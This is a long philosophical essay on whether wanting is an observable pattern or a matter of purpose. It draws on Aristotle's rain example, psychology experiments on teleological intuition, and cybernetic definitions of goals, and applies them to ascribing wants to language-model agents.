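# Is "want" an empirical or a teleological category, and what follows for ascribing goals to AI systems

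## What is being asked when we ask whether something wants something?

To want something is to be in a state that is directed at an outcome and would be satisfied by it. People ascribe wants to each other, to animals, and now to computer programs. Philosophers, who often call this state "desire", have argued since antiquity about what makes such an ascription true. The argument now has practical importance because some AI systems carry out long tasks on their own.

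If a man walks to the kitchen, fills a glass and drinks, people say that he wanted a drink, but hardly anyone would seriously say that a cloud wanted to rain. Yet the man and the cloud are both physical systems, made of the same kinds of particles and subject to the same laws. Suppose an observer recorded the position and motion of every particle in both of them for an afternoon. Her record would include the cooling vapour, the falling drops, the man's nerve impulses and the swing of his arm, but it would not show what any of these was for. What would she have to add to the record, or notice in it, before she could say that only the man wanted anything?

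To say that something wants something, we need at least a standard that events can meet or fail to meet. Philosophers call this a satisfaction condition, which specifies what would have to be true for the want to be fulfilled. If a man goes to a tap for water and finds it dry, his want is unfulfilled, but he still wanted water. Rain sometimes evaporates before it reaches the ground, but that doesn't leave the cloud with an unfulfilled want unless somebody can say what the rain was for.

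A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) says what something is for, or what it was done to achieve. Johansen, in *From Craft to Nature*, a study of how the idea arose in Greece, gives its basic form as "X came about for the sake of Y". Tugby, in *Teleology*, a survey and defence of the subject, thinks it is a misunderstanding to worry that such explanations make the future act on the past. They are reputed to do so because the drink comes after the walk to the kitchen. But a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so the explanation cannot depend on a later act of cutting. The dry tap shows the same about wants, because the man walks to the kitchen for a drink he never gets.

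### Two questions that are easy to run together

People identify members of an empirical category, such as liquids or fevers, by observation or experiment. A teleological category applies only when we describe events as happening for the sake of an end. Function is one such category. A function is what a part or behaviour is supposed to do, so failing to do it counts as a malfunction. Failing to pump is therefore a malfunction in a heart but not in a stone.

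Under these definitions, the two categories are compatible. A doctor can identify a fever with a thermometer without knowing what, if anything, the fever is for, and a physiologist can still ask whether the extra heat helps the body fight infection. Laboratory work can also answer a teleological question. Tugby recounts how biologists in the 1960s set out to discover what the thymus, a small organ in the chest, is for, and how their successful work led to the T cells and to a good part of modern immunology. Evidence can also correct the belief that something has no purpose. Tugby had always thought a donkey's curled upper lip in a photograph was an accident of pose, until he learnt that the movement exposes an organ that senses pheromones.

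Organs are not wants, and a sceptic can reply that the laboratory found out only what the thymus does, while biologists added the claim about what it is for. That reply depends on separating two questions. The first is whether calling something a want requires describing events as being for an end. The second is whether observation can confirm or refute such a description. Someone may answer yes to both, hold that wants are purposive but that no observation could establish a purpose, or deny that "want" requires any talk of purposes.

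Philosophers and scientists have defended different accounts of wanting. Some hold that it is a pattern of behaviour, such as reaching the same outcome from many starting points, which anyone with enough observations can detect. Others hold that it is a state of a brain or program that helps cause the behaviour and that an investigator could in principle find. Several philosophers of action think that purposes cannot be reduced to causes, so a complete list of movements and inner states would still leave out what the agent was doing and why. Others argue that a thing has ends because selection or learning shaped it, or because it must act to keep itself in existence. Still others treat "want" as a description worth using when it predicts well, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance.

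Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book against building superintelligent AI, ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and leave the answer to the reader's definition of the word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay on their book, flatly rejects this, on the grounds that whether a system wants anything affects what we should predict it will do. Leaving the matter to definition seems good enough for Stockfish at the board, since it will find strong moves whatever anyone calls them. It becomes a problem when people use the word to predict behavior beyond the cases they have seen. A man who badly wants to win a game will object if someone tips over the board. Nobody expects this of Stockfish, including people who say it wants to win, so they need to explain how far the want extends and how they know.

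### Aristotle on rain and corn

Rain became the standard example of purposelessness in the fourth century BC. Johansen notes that earlier Greek thinkers who explained the cosmos by purposes generally did so because they believed a divine intelligence had made it. Aristotle looked for purposes in nature that did not depend on a planner. He counted the end a thing serves as one of four kinds of cause, alongside its matter, its form and the source of its motion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, he held that the four were irreducible and that a single thing could have more than one. He therefore thought that explaining a thing fully in terms of its matter did not rule out its also having an end.

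In *Physics*, book II, chapter 8, Aristotle considers a difficulty for his own view. Rain seems to fall out of necessity, not for the good of the corn, so why shouldn't the rest of nature work the same way? Vapor that rises must cool, turn to water and fall, and the corn grows as a result. If the rain instead ruins a man's crop on the threshing floor, it did not fall for that purpose either.

The imagined opponent then extends the example to living bodies. Perhaps front teeth come up sharp and molars broad by the same sort of necessity, and their usefulness for tearing and grinding is a coincidence. On this view, creatures whose parts happened to fit together survived, and the rest perished, like the man-faced oxen in the poetry of Empedocles, an earlier philosopher. This argument threatens the doctrine that the parts of organisms develop because of the good ends they serve. *Aristotle, Teleology,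 and Reduction* (Meyer, 1992) describes that doctrine as central to Aristotle's philosophy of nature.

Aristotle's reply runs in four steps:

1. Teeth, and natural things generally, come about in the same way always or for the most part.
2. Nothing that comes about by luck or chance does so. Frequent rain in winter does not seem to be a coincidence, though rain in the hottest days of summer does.
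3. Such things are either coincidences or for the sake of something.
4. Since they are not coincidences, they are for the sake of something.

Readers have long disagreed about whether Aristotle thought winter rain has a purpose. If everything is either a coincidence or for something, and winter rain is no coincidence, then it must be for something, and the obvious candidate in the passage is the corn. David Furley (1985) and David Sedley (1991) attribute that conclusion to Aristotle. Sedley also attributes to him the view that nature is arranged for human benefit, and takes the Greek phrase, literally "as Zeus rains", as a sign of it. Robert Wardy (1993) thinks this makes too much of the phrase. Rossi (2010), in *Aristóteles y la lluvia, una vez más*, agrees, pointing out that Homer already used the verb with Zeus as its subject. Rossi counts Wardy and Lindsay Judson (2005) among the few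 recent scholars who deny that Aristotle's rain falls for the crops, and she defends their view. Thomas Aquinas had already read the same chapter as denying that rain has a purpose.

Scharle (2015), in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, reports that most scholars now read Aristotle as saying that winter rain falls for the sake of the corn, and argues against them. In her view, the third step cannot mean that every event is either a coincidence or for something, because Aristotle himself says that the liver regularly produces bile as a by-product of its work and that the bile serves no end. The choice between coincidence and purpose therefore covers only the things under dispute, such as teeth, which already look purposive. She also points out that Aristotle's opponent had offered rain and corn as a plain case of chance and had already said that cold makes the water come down, so telling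 him that rain is seasonal would give him no reason to change his mind. On her reading, winter rain is simply an example of something that is no accident, and the argument no longer involves the corn.

This seems the better reading, although rain still has an end under it. Scharle believes that for Aristotle water has an end of its own, independent of plants and animals. In a student paper, *Elemental Teleology and an Interpretation of the Rainfall Example in Physics 2.8*, Kinlaw (2008) identifies the end of an element's motion as its proper place of rest. In *Climate and Teleology in Aristotle's Physics II.8*, Dominick (2011) distinguishes weather from climate. On this account, a given shower falls of necessity and helps the crops by chance, while the regular and beneficial pattern of the seasons may well serve a purpose.

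Whatever Aristotle thought about rain, his reply contains an empirical test for purposes, which is whether the thing happens always or for the most part. Passing this test is not sufficient, since bile occurs regularly but, in Aristotle's view, has no purpose. Olesiak (2015), in *Necessity and the physicalist account in Aristotle's Physics*, draws a different test from the opponent's remark about the threshing floor. Someone sending rain for the sake of the wheat would act like a good gardener and send it according to the wheat's needs. Rain does not vary in this way, so no one is sending it for the wheat. This test can also be checked by observation. Olesiak objects that it takes deliberate human action as the model for every kind of purpose, which Aristotle did not do. For Aristotle, an acorn's end is the oak it grows into unless something prevents it, even though the acorn does not picture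 an oak or choose anything.

If Aristotle is right that an acorn has an end, becoming an oak, without having a desire, then showing that a system's behaviour is for something is not enough to show that the system wants it. Similarly, saying that a system has a goal, meaning an outcome it pursues, need not imply that it has a desire.

### Six test cases

Any account of wanting has to give a verdict on particular things, and six of them between them put most accounts under strain.

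The cloud is a less clear negative example than it is meant to be, since people in psychological experiments will often accept that clouds are for raining, and Tugby is willing to say that the whole water cycle might well be a goal-directed system. A marble in a bowl is an even harder case for anyone who relies on behaviour to identify goals. It ends up at the bottom wherever on the side you release it, and it comes back if you push it away. Philosophers call these two features plasticity and persistence and have often used them as marks of a goal, yet few people would say the marble has one.

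A thermostat returns a room to a set temperature after every disturbance. The function of its bimetallic strip is to gauge the temperature by bending with the heat, so a strip that has stopped bending is faulty. But the householder chose the temperature, so the goal may belong to the householder rather than the thermostat. Most people would say that a rat pressing a lever that delivers food wants the food, but the pressing alone does not show whether the rat is pursuing the food or repeating a movement that earlier food reinforced.

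A person who fetches an umbrella clearly wants something. She can say that she wants to stay dry, and she would leave the umbrella at home if she thought the sky was clearing. But an onlooker who sees only her walk to the cupboard cannot tell whether she wants to stay dry or to return the umbrella to the neighbour who lent it. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the same observations fit several incompatible wants.

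The last case is a language-model agent, such as one that a programmer has told to repair faulty software. Its core is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. They then usually train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores how good each attempt was, and an algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a second network fitted to human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether the repaired software passes its tests. The result of this training is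 a policy, a rule that takes a system from its situation to its action. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. To turn the model into an agent, developers run it in a loop, so that some of its output goes to other programs as commands and the results come back as new text for it to continue. A utility function also scores how good things are for an agent, but theorists normally use it to describe choices. The agent they describe picks the action a with the greatest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes o, where U(o) is the utility of an outcome and P(o | a) is its probability given that action. Developers do not ordinarily write a utility function into a language model, and the reward function they use in training usually plays no part once the agent is at work.

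None of these technical terms means "want", though people easily start treating them as if they did. In *Screaming in a windowless van*, a lay essay on AI, Brown reports a practitioner's suggestion that a trained policy might be thought of as the system's internal motivation. That may turn out to be right, but a policy in the technical sense is only a rule that maps situations to actions, and one could write such a rule for the marble.

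The language-model agent also differs from the other machines in producing sentences about what it wants. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, recounts asking ChatGPT why it wanted to talk about things. He got the answer that "want" was a figure of speech, together with an acknowledgement of "optimization pressure" behind its conversational tactics. When the person with the umbrella says what she wants, her listeners normally believe her. ChatGPT's answer does not deserve the same trust, whether it is read as denying a want or admitting one, because training shapes what a model writes about itself and could have produced the same answer whether or not the model wanted anything.

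## Why do people say that clouds are for raining?

People usually decide whether a thing wants something by watching it or talking to it and forming an impression, and seldom by applying a theory. If these impressions were reliable, we could use them to identify wants before defining what a want is. Psychologists have tested such impressions since the 1940s, often with things that hardly anyone believes have wants or purposes, and people often see wants or purposes in these things anyway.

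### Triangles with motives

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The film-makers animated the cardboard shapes by moving them slightly between exposures.

The experimenters told the first group, 34 women, only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the movements as the actions of living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The other viewer wrote about triangles and rectangles, though she called the large triangle "he" before the end of her account.

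A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people and to say what kind of people they were. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, domineering or something similar. Because the instructions told viewers to see the shapes as people, this agreement doesn't show how readily viewers see agents unprompted. But it does suggest that viewers who are looking for motives tend to find the same ones.

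That agreement broke down when a third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All except two still described human actions, but one saw a prisoner and his executioner, another a married couple quarrelling over a child, and a third a man struggling with Fate. Viewers tended to credit an action to whichever shape moved first, so reversing the film turned the attacker into the victim. Nobody thought the door was pushing the triangles, presumably because the door never moved unless a shape was touching it.

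Heider and Simmel remark that seeing one shape chase another already seems to involve seeing that the first wants to catch the second. But the movement alone did not determine which want viewers ascribed. Of the fourteen viewers in the first group who gave a cause for the disc entering the house during the fight, eleven thought it was hiding or running for shelter, two thought the large triangle had pushed it in, and one thought it did not want to be with the large triangle. Viewers decided between such motives by looking at what happened before, after and nearby.

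The experimenters were studying how these impressions arise and did not ask whether they were correct. The impressions were false as claims about the cardboard, but the viewers may still have been right that someone had staged a chase.

How much should such an impression count as evidence? It counts to the extent that people have it more often when a want is present than when it is absent, which we can write as a ratio:

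P(impression | want) / P(impression | no want)

In the first group, the ratio's bottom number was 33 out of 34. The top number cannot be more than 1, so the ratio for displays like this one is at most 34/33, or about 1.03. Seeing a chase on that screen should therefore barely change anyone's opinion about whether a shape wants anything. The figure comes from one film and 34 students, and applying it to dogs or people would be a mistake.

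### What children say about clouds and rocks

Clouds don't pursue goals, and people who see a purpose in them usually mean a function rather than a want. In *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, Kelemen (1999) studied this with 16 four- and five-year-olds and 16 undergraduates. An experimenter showed them 22 photographs while a puppet pointed at each object, or at a part of it, and asked "What's the X for?" She had warned them that the puppet was not very clever and sometimes asked silly questions, and had taught them to say when a question was silly or when they didn't know the answer.

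The children's most common answer about the cloud was "for rain", and about the mountain, "to climb". Over all the pictures, children gave a purpose 68 per cent of the time and adults 55 per cent. The two groups agreed about clocks and teeth, and differed mainly over clouds, mountains, their parts and, less clearly, whole animals. The children were not just making up answers. When the puppet asked about two unfamiliar instruments with invented names, they often admitted they didn't know, and gave a purpose only 31 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for familiar objects such as jeans.

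This famous result is thin evidence about clouds. The only non-living natural objects in the study were one cloud and one mountain, and the adults also gave these a purpose 38 per cent of the time. The children may also have meant only that rain is what clouds do. To check, Kelemen had 24 more children and 24 more adults listen to two characters disagree. The first said that a tiger, for example, is made for something and that this is why it is here. The second said that it isn't made for anything and that walking and eating are just things it can do. The children tended to side with the first character whatever the object was, while the adults did so only for some kinds of thing. De Smedt and De Cruz (2020), in *Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?*, object that only the first character offered an explanation. A child who likes explanations would choose that character even without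 believing that tigers are made for something.

Kelemen's *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999) largely avoids this problem because both answer choices were explanations. She asked 48 schoolchildren and 16 undergraduates about a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. For the rock, they could choose either a physical explanation, that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time, or a purpose. For half of them, the purpose served the rock, whose points stopped animals from sitting on it and smashing it. For the others, it served the animals, which could scratch themselves on the points. The table gives the percentage of trials across all four objects on which each group chose the purpose.

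| Group | Purpose serves the object | Purpose serves others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grade (about 7) | 78 | 63 | 71 |
| Second grade (about 8) | 72 | 78 | 75 |
| Fourth grade (about 10) | 44 | 69 | 57 |
| Adults | 13 | 9 | 11 |

Guessing would produce 50 per cent, so the ten-year-olds' overall preference was slight, although they clearly favoured purposes that served others. In a second experiment, an experimenter told new groups of children that scientists think clouds form when water warms, rises as vapour and cools into drops. This is close to what Aristotle's opponent said about rain. The experimenter then asked the children to think like scientists. Only the fourth-graders became less likely to choose purposes.

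Children do not seem to simply copy their parents either. Kelemen, Callanan, Casler and colleagues (2005), in *Why things happen*, interviewed Mexican-descent mothers over two weeks about their preschool children's questions. Most of the questions could have been requests for either a cause or a purpose, and parents generally answered with causes.

### Hurry, schooling and illness

Adults reject most of these purposes when they have time to think, but the tendency to accept them doesn't disappear. De Smedt and De Cruz describe an experiment in which time pressure made undergraduates more likely to accept false explanations based on purpose, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. It didn't make them more likely to accept false explanations based on mechanism, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so they weren't just being careless.

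In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) tested whether physical scientists, who explicitly reject purposes as explanations of natural phenomena, would accept them when they had little time to judge. The tendency persisted, and in the paper's subtitle they call purpose-based reasoning "a cognitive default". Education weakens this tendency. According to De Smedt and De Cruz, people with doctorates accept fewer faulty purposes than people with less education, but a doctorate in science makes no more difference than one in the humanities. Among Romani adults in Romania, those with more years of school accepted fewer purposes for things like sand.

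Alzheimer's disease can undo some of this. Patients are more inclined to say that rain exists so that plants and animals have water, while healthy people of the same age tend to choose condensation as the explanation. De Smedt and De Cruz take all this to mean that people fall back on explaining things by their purpose when they have no other explanation.

If so, the sense of purpose is a poor detector, because it depends heavily on what the observer knows. Schooling can change a child's answer about a cloud without any change in the cloud. The adults in the rock study chose a purpose in only 11 per cent of trials, so by the earlier arithmetic, an adult's judgment that something has a purpose could carry a ratio of up to about nine. But the adults probably did better because they knew something about how rocks form, not because of a keener sense of purpose. Where adults lack such knowledge,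 they may do little better than the children.

### Design, or a relation?

So far we have counted the children's answers as mistakes. De Smedt and De Cruz report Elqayam and Evans's objection that an experiment can show how widely people ascribe purposes but cannot by itself show that they are wrong to do so. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which answers are errors. Deciding this seems safe enough for pointy rocks but is less safe for clouds, since Tugby is willing to call the water cycle goal-directed.

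Kelemen suggests that children learn very early that people use objects to get what they want and, lacking other explanations, suppose that someone made natural things for a purpose too. In the title of her later paper, *Intuitive Theists?* (2004), she raises the possibility that this amounts to an untaught belief in a creator.

In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin propose instead that "clouds are for raining" may express a relation between clouds and the creatures that need rain, seen from the creatures' point of view. In their example, someone asks whether pine trees grow in the California mountains because the trees provide homes for birds. A person thinking about trees one at a time will say no, since trees grow from seeds, but a person thinking about the trees and birds together may say yes, because the birds nest in the pines, eat insects that harm them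 and spread their seeds. This second answer doesn't require anyone to have designed the trees.

Two puzzles led them to this view. Infants distinguish animate beings from artefacts, so it would be strange for schoolchildren to start confusing them. And Indigenous people who know far more about local ecology than most Western-educated adults often talk in ways that researchers would score as mistaken. Menominee children and adults, for example, may say that porcupines kill trees by stripping the bark but help the forest by letting in light. People who can say this are unlikely to be confused about causes.

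If ojalehto and colleagues are right, a child who says that clouds are for raining is not ascribing a want to the cloud, because any want or need involved is that of the animal that drinks the rain.

The answers researchers have collected do not settle the matter, because a child could agree that clouds give animals water on either reading. ojalehto and colleagues make three predictions that could help: people should accept several purposes for the same thing, the purposes should depend on a point of view, and none of this should depend on believing in a designer. An experimenter could ask a child what rain is for if you are a frog, what it is for if you are a bird with an open nest, and whether clouds were for raining before anything was alive to drink. If the child thinks someone made clouds in order to rain, the answers should stay much the same and fit what the child says about where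 clouds came from. If the child is thinking about who needs the rain, the purpose should change with the creature and disappear when there are no creatures.

Until someone runs such a test, the rock study gives a little support to each reading. The ten-year-olds mostly chose purposes that helped animals, as the relational reading predicts. But the seven-year-olds tended to choose the explanation that the points protected the rock, which most Western adults would say doesn't need protecting. Children may well think in both ways, in different proportions at different ages.

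### Machines that talk

The shapes in the film suggested a mind only through movement, whereas chatbots produce language, which people ordinarily take as an expression of what someone thinks and wants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people read human traits into AI, traces the problem back to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, whose users credited it with understanding because of superficial verbal cues. The reviewers propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud, and warn that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a program.

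The impression also depends on the observer. Freire and colleagues describe work by Spatola and colleagues, who showed people examples of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs were more willing to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs were more willing to attribute emotion, but not thought. Grammar may also play a part, since the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker.

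The philosophers Cappelen and Dever think today's systems differ importantly from ELIZA, because a user who keeps talking to ELIZA soon loses the impression of an agent, but with a large language model the impression survives. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that even perfect consistency would not show the impression to be correct, because a better performance might only strengthen the illusion. Cappelen and Dever have a point, since an impression that holds up under questioning is better evidence than one that collapses. But it helps to establish a want only if a system without wants would have failed the same questioning. As with ChatGPT's remarks about itself, training could produce convincing talk about wants whether or not the model has any.

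Freire and colleagues acknowledge that none of this makes every such attribution false. They want people to judge each capacity separately, and they call a system that pursues goals specified by its users or designers an "agentic tool", without assuming that it has human-like motives.

One popular explanation of over-attribution depends on some attributions being true. The psychologist Justin Barrett, following Stewart Guthrie, argues that people evolved to detect agents too readily because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. But this tendency would have been an advantage only if some bushes really did hide predators. Anyone who thinks that observers project all goals onto the world therefore needs a further argument. Heider and Simmel mention two animals running in file through high grass. If a rabbit is in front and a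 dog is behind, an onlooker sees a chase. She is probably right, and unlike the viewers of the film, she can rely on knowing what dogs do to rabbits.

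## Is wanting a pattern of behaviour that anyone can observe?

If wanting is simply a pattern of behaviour, an onlooker can test for it in anything, including a machine she has never seen before. She can disturb the thing, watch what it does and check whether its behaviour fits the pattern. This would serve her better than having to rely on what she knows about dogs and rabbits. She also wouldn't have to describe any event as being for an end, because "purpose" would just be a name for something she could record.

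### Purpose as feedback

The best-known attempt to define purpose this way grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed studying animals and machines by comparing what goes into them with what comes out, ignoring how they are built. Their ideas became part of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

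"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship qualifies. A clock doesn't, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun doesn't either, because someone can fire it at random.

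They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. To get something more precise, they single out behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the distance remaining between the object and its goal controls what the object does next. A simple model shows how this works. Let e be the error, the distance from the goal, and let k be the strength of the correction:

next e = (1 − k) × e

If k is 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If k is 1.5, the object overshoots each time but still gets closer, with errors of 8, −4, 2 and −1. If k is 2.5, each correction makes the error larger, from 8 to −12, 18 and −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this last case to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, who tries to drink from a glass. As the glass nears his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

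An observer can test for feedback without opening the machine. One machine may steer by the light of a lamp, while another can't detect light but starts out pointing at the lamp. Both will hit the lamp if it stays put, but if the observer moves it after they set off, only the first will turn. The definition also avoids the old worry about the future acting on the past, because each error comes before the correction it produces.

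The patient with the glass is a problem for the definition, because nobody could tell from his swinging hand that he was trying to bring the glass to his mouth. The examiner knows because she asked him to. Rosenblueth and colleagues also claim that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, since we select a purpose when we lift a glass, not a set of muscle movements. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what happens inside a person, which their method was supposed to leave out.

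The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he points out that a still object counts as "behaving" if the things around it move, because its relation to its surroundings changes. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a thesis on the history of cybernetics, recounts a more damaging example. In it, a ship tows a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The rope pulls the torpedo back into line whenever a wave pushes it aside, and the torpedo eventually hits the ship. Taylor thought this torpedo would therefore have as good a claim to a purpose as a homing torpedo.

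In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they wrote. According to Malapi-Nelson, they dismissed some of his points as merely verbal, and their best reply was that his picture of causes was too simple for complex systems. They also asked him to imagine a car following a man in order to run him down, a passage quoted at the start of *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism was steering.

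They could have answered Taylor's rope example more directly. The 1943 paper limits purpose to "active" behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, whereas the towed torpedo gets its energy from the ship. But the same paper classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy comes from the air. By that rule, a vulture gliding down to a carcass has no purpose, so the rule can't be right and Taylor's counterexample still holds.

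The car example is harder to dismiss. An onlooker may see no difference between the two cars while the chase lasts. Taylor thought that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for some outcome and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. He also noted that a person doesn't need to watch his own behaviour to know his purpose. The driver already knows before the car moves that he means to run the man down.

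### Plasticity and persistence

Other writers tried to identify goals from what a system would do under different conditions. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), pointed out that an action and its circumstances can vary together. For example, a gunner's aim and a plane's later position both depend on where the plane was when he aimed. The shell hits the plane over a range of starting positions, which would not happen if he aimed the same way each time.

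The philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), gave plasticity an exact definition. Take a system and a possible goal G, and collect all the conditions c under which the system would reach it:

V(G) = {c : the system reaches G under c}

A system is plastic with respect to an outcome G if it can reach G from more than one starting condition, and the more such conditions there are, the more plastic it is. It is persistent if it can still reach G when conditions change after it has set out. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) illustrates both with a bacterium in water that has more food in one direction. The bacterium can start anywhere in the gradient and keeps drifting off course, but on average it still moves towards the food. A thrown ball, by contrast, does not return to its path after a gust of wind.

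A marble in a bowl has both features too. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by also requiring that the variables controlling the system be independent, meaning that at any given moment each could have had any value in its range, whatever the values of the others. In a heated house, for example, the room could be at 10 degrees with the furnace on or off, and only the thermostat makes one of these combinations usual. The marble's position and the force pulling it back are not independent in this way. If a marble of mass m sits a small distance x from the bottom of a round bowl of radius R, the force is about mgx/R, where g is the strength of gravity, so the marble's position determines the force.

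With these three conditions in hand, we can disturb some of the test cases and see how they come out.

Suppose dry air drifts in below a raincloud over a field, so that the rain evaporates on the way down. The cloud does nothing to compensate. If the sun warms it, it thins out and disappears, and if the wind carries it over the next valley, it rains there instead. It shows no persistence in raining on the field, or even in raining at all, so it does not have the goal of raining, which is the conclusion most people would want.

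The marble returns to the bottom of the bowl when we push it from any side, but a pencil laid across the bowl will stop it, even though it could reach the bottom by rolling around the end. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James emphasised the difference between being stopped by an obstacle and finding a way past it. He observed that iron filings drawn to a magnet will stay pressed against a card placed in the way, while Romeo will find a way over the wall to Juliet. The marble is plastic and persistent over a narrow range of disturbances, so it would have a goal if not for Nagel's condition.

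It is less clear whether that condition excludes the marble. One could object that if we may imagine rewiring the house, we may also imagine a flatter bowl, in which the marble would be pulled less strongly at the same distance from the bottom. The best reply is probably that the thermostat and the furnace are separate parts, either of which can break while the other goes on working, and nothing in the bowl could break in this way. This seems to be a real difference, but to find it we have to know how the system is put together, which we can't learn by watching the marble roll.

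When we open a window, the thermostat keeps the furnace on for longer and the room returns to 20 degrees. It meets all three conditions and so has a goal, but the goal we infer from its behaviour can differ from what the thermostat is for. If we hold a candle under its metal strip, the furnace stays off while the room freezes. Judging by behaviour alone, we should say that the system aims to keep the strip at a certain curvature, and that it warms the room only because the two usually go together. The householder would say that the goal was a warm room and that the candle made the thermostat misread the temperature. She knows what the thermostat is for, and she didn't learn this by disturbing it.

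If we lock the kitchen door on a man who is going for a drink, he walks around to the back, and if the tap is dry, he looks for a bottle. He passes the test over a far wider range of disturbances than the thermostat does. But he might also answer the telephone, get caught up in the conversation and never reach the kitchen, even though he wanted a drink when he got up. A man who is completely paralysed may want a drink very badly and do nothing to get one.

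### Goals that don't exist and goals that coincide

In the late 1950s, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for accounts of this kind. The first is that the goal may not exist. A cat can crouch at a mousehole to catch a mouse when the mouse has long since gone. On the feedback account, the cat's purpose is a relation to another object, and signals from that object guide its behaviour, but here there is no object to send signals.

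Braithwaite's definition works better here because it concerns what would happen. If a mouse came out, the cat would pounce. The definition works less well for goals that nobody could reach. For centuries, people tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which mathematicians proved impossible in 1882. V(G) is empty for that goal, so by Braithwaite's definition none of them can have been pursuing it. It would be wrong to say they were instead pursuing something possible, such as being convinced that they had found a construction, because someone who only wanted to be convinced would have had no reason to check the proof.

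The second difficulty is underdetermination. Under some conditions a cat crouching at a mousehole catches a mouse, and under others its owner feels sorry for it and brings it cream. The cat is plastic with respect to both outcomes, but it isn't crouching there for the cream.

Further tests can rule out many of the unwanted goals. Every trip to the kitchen wears down the carpet a little, but if we take up the carpet, the man still goes. An observer can tell two candidate goals apart whenever she can arrange for one to occur without the other, as the candle does for the strip and the room. She can never try every arrangement, so at least two goals will always fit all the tests so far. This doesn't seem to be a special problem for wants, because any finite set of observations in physics also fits rival hypotheses. But it does mean that someone who has watched a system reach the same outcome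 a thousand times, always in similar conditions, may know very little about its goal.

### Apples and punches

Bertrand Russell suggested a simpler way to pick out the goal. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he starts from a hungry animal, which moves restlessly until it has eaten and then settles down. He calls such a series of movements a behaviour-cycle, and takes its purpose to be the result that normally ends it and leaves the animal quiet. Human desire works the same way, he thinks, except that people often have a belief about what would bring them rest. He calls the desire conscious if that belief is true, and says they are mistaken about what they desire if it is false.

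This theory is attractive because an observer can use it to find out what an animal desires without knowing anything about its mind. It also explains how a man can work for years to become famous and then discover that fame was not what he wanted.

Ludwig Wittgenstein replied, in notes published as *Philosophical Remarks*, that if he wanted an apple and someone punched him in the stomach, taking away his appetite, then on Russell's theory he had wanted the punch all along. Russell could answer that his theory allows for accidents that interrupt the cycle, and that the punch is surely one. But finding an apple by the road is also an accident, so we can't say that the punch interrupted the behaviour and the apple completed it unless we already know which of them the man wanted.

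The example works because a want can end when something satisfies it or when something merely removes it. Satisfying a want may also fail to end the restlessness that came with it, as when a man gets exactly the job he wanted and is as restless as before.

A better behavioural account might be able to deal with the punch. An observer could offer the man several things that would end his behaviour and see which he goes for, rather than waiting to see what ends it. Between an apple and a punch, he will choose the apple. She could then hide the apple or put it on a high shelf, and see whether he looks for it or fetches a chair. On this revised account, a system wants G if, over a wide range of conditions, it adjusts its behaviour in ways that bring G about, and goes for G over other things that would also end that behaviour.

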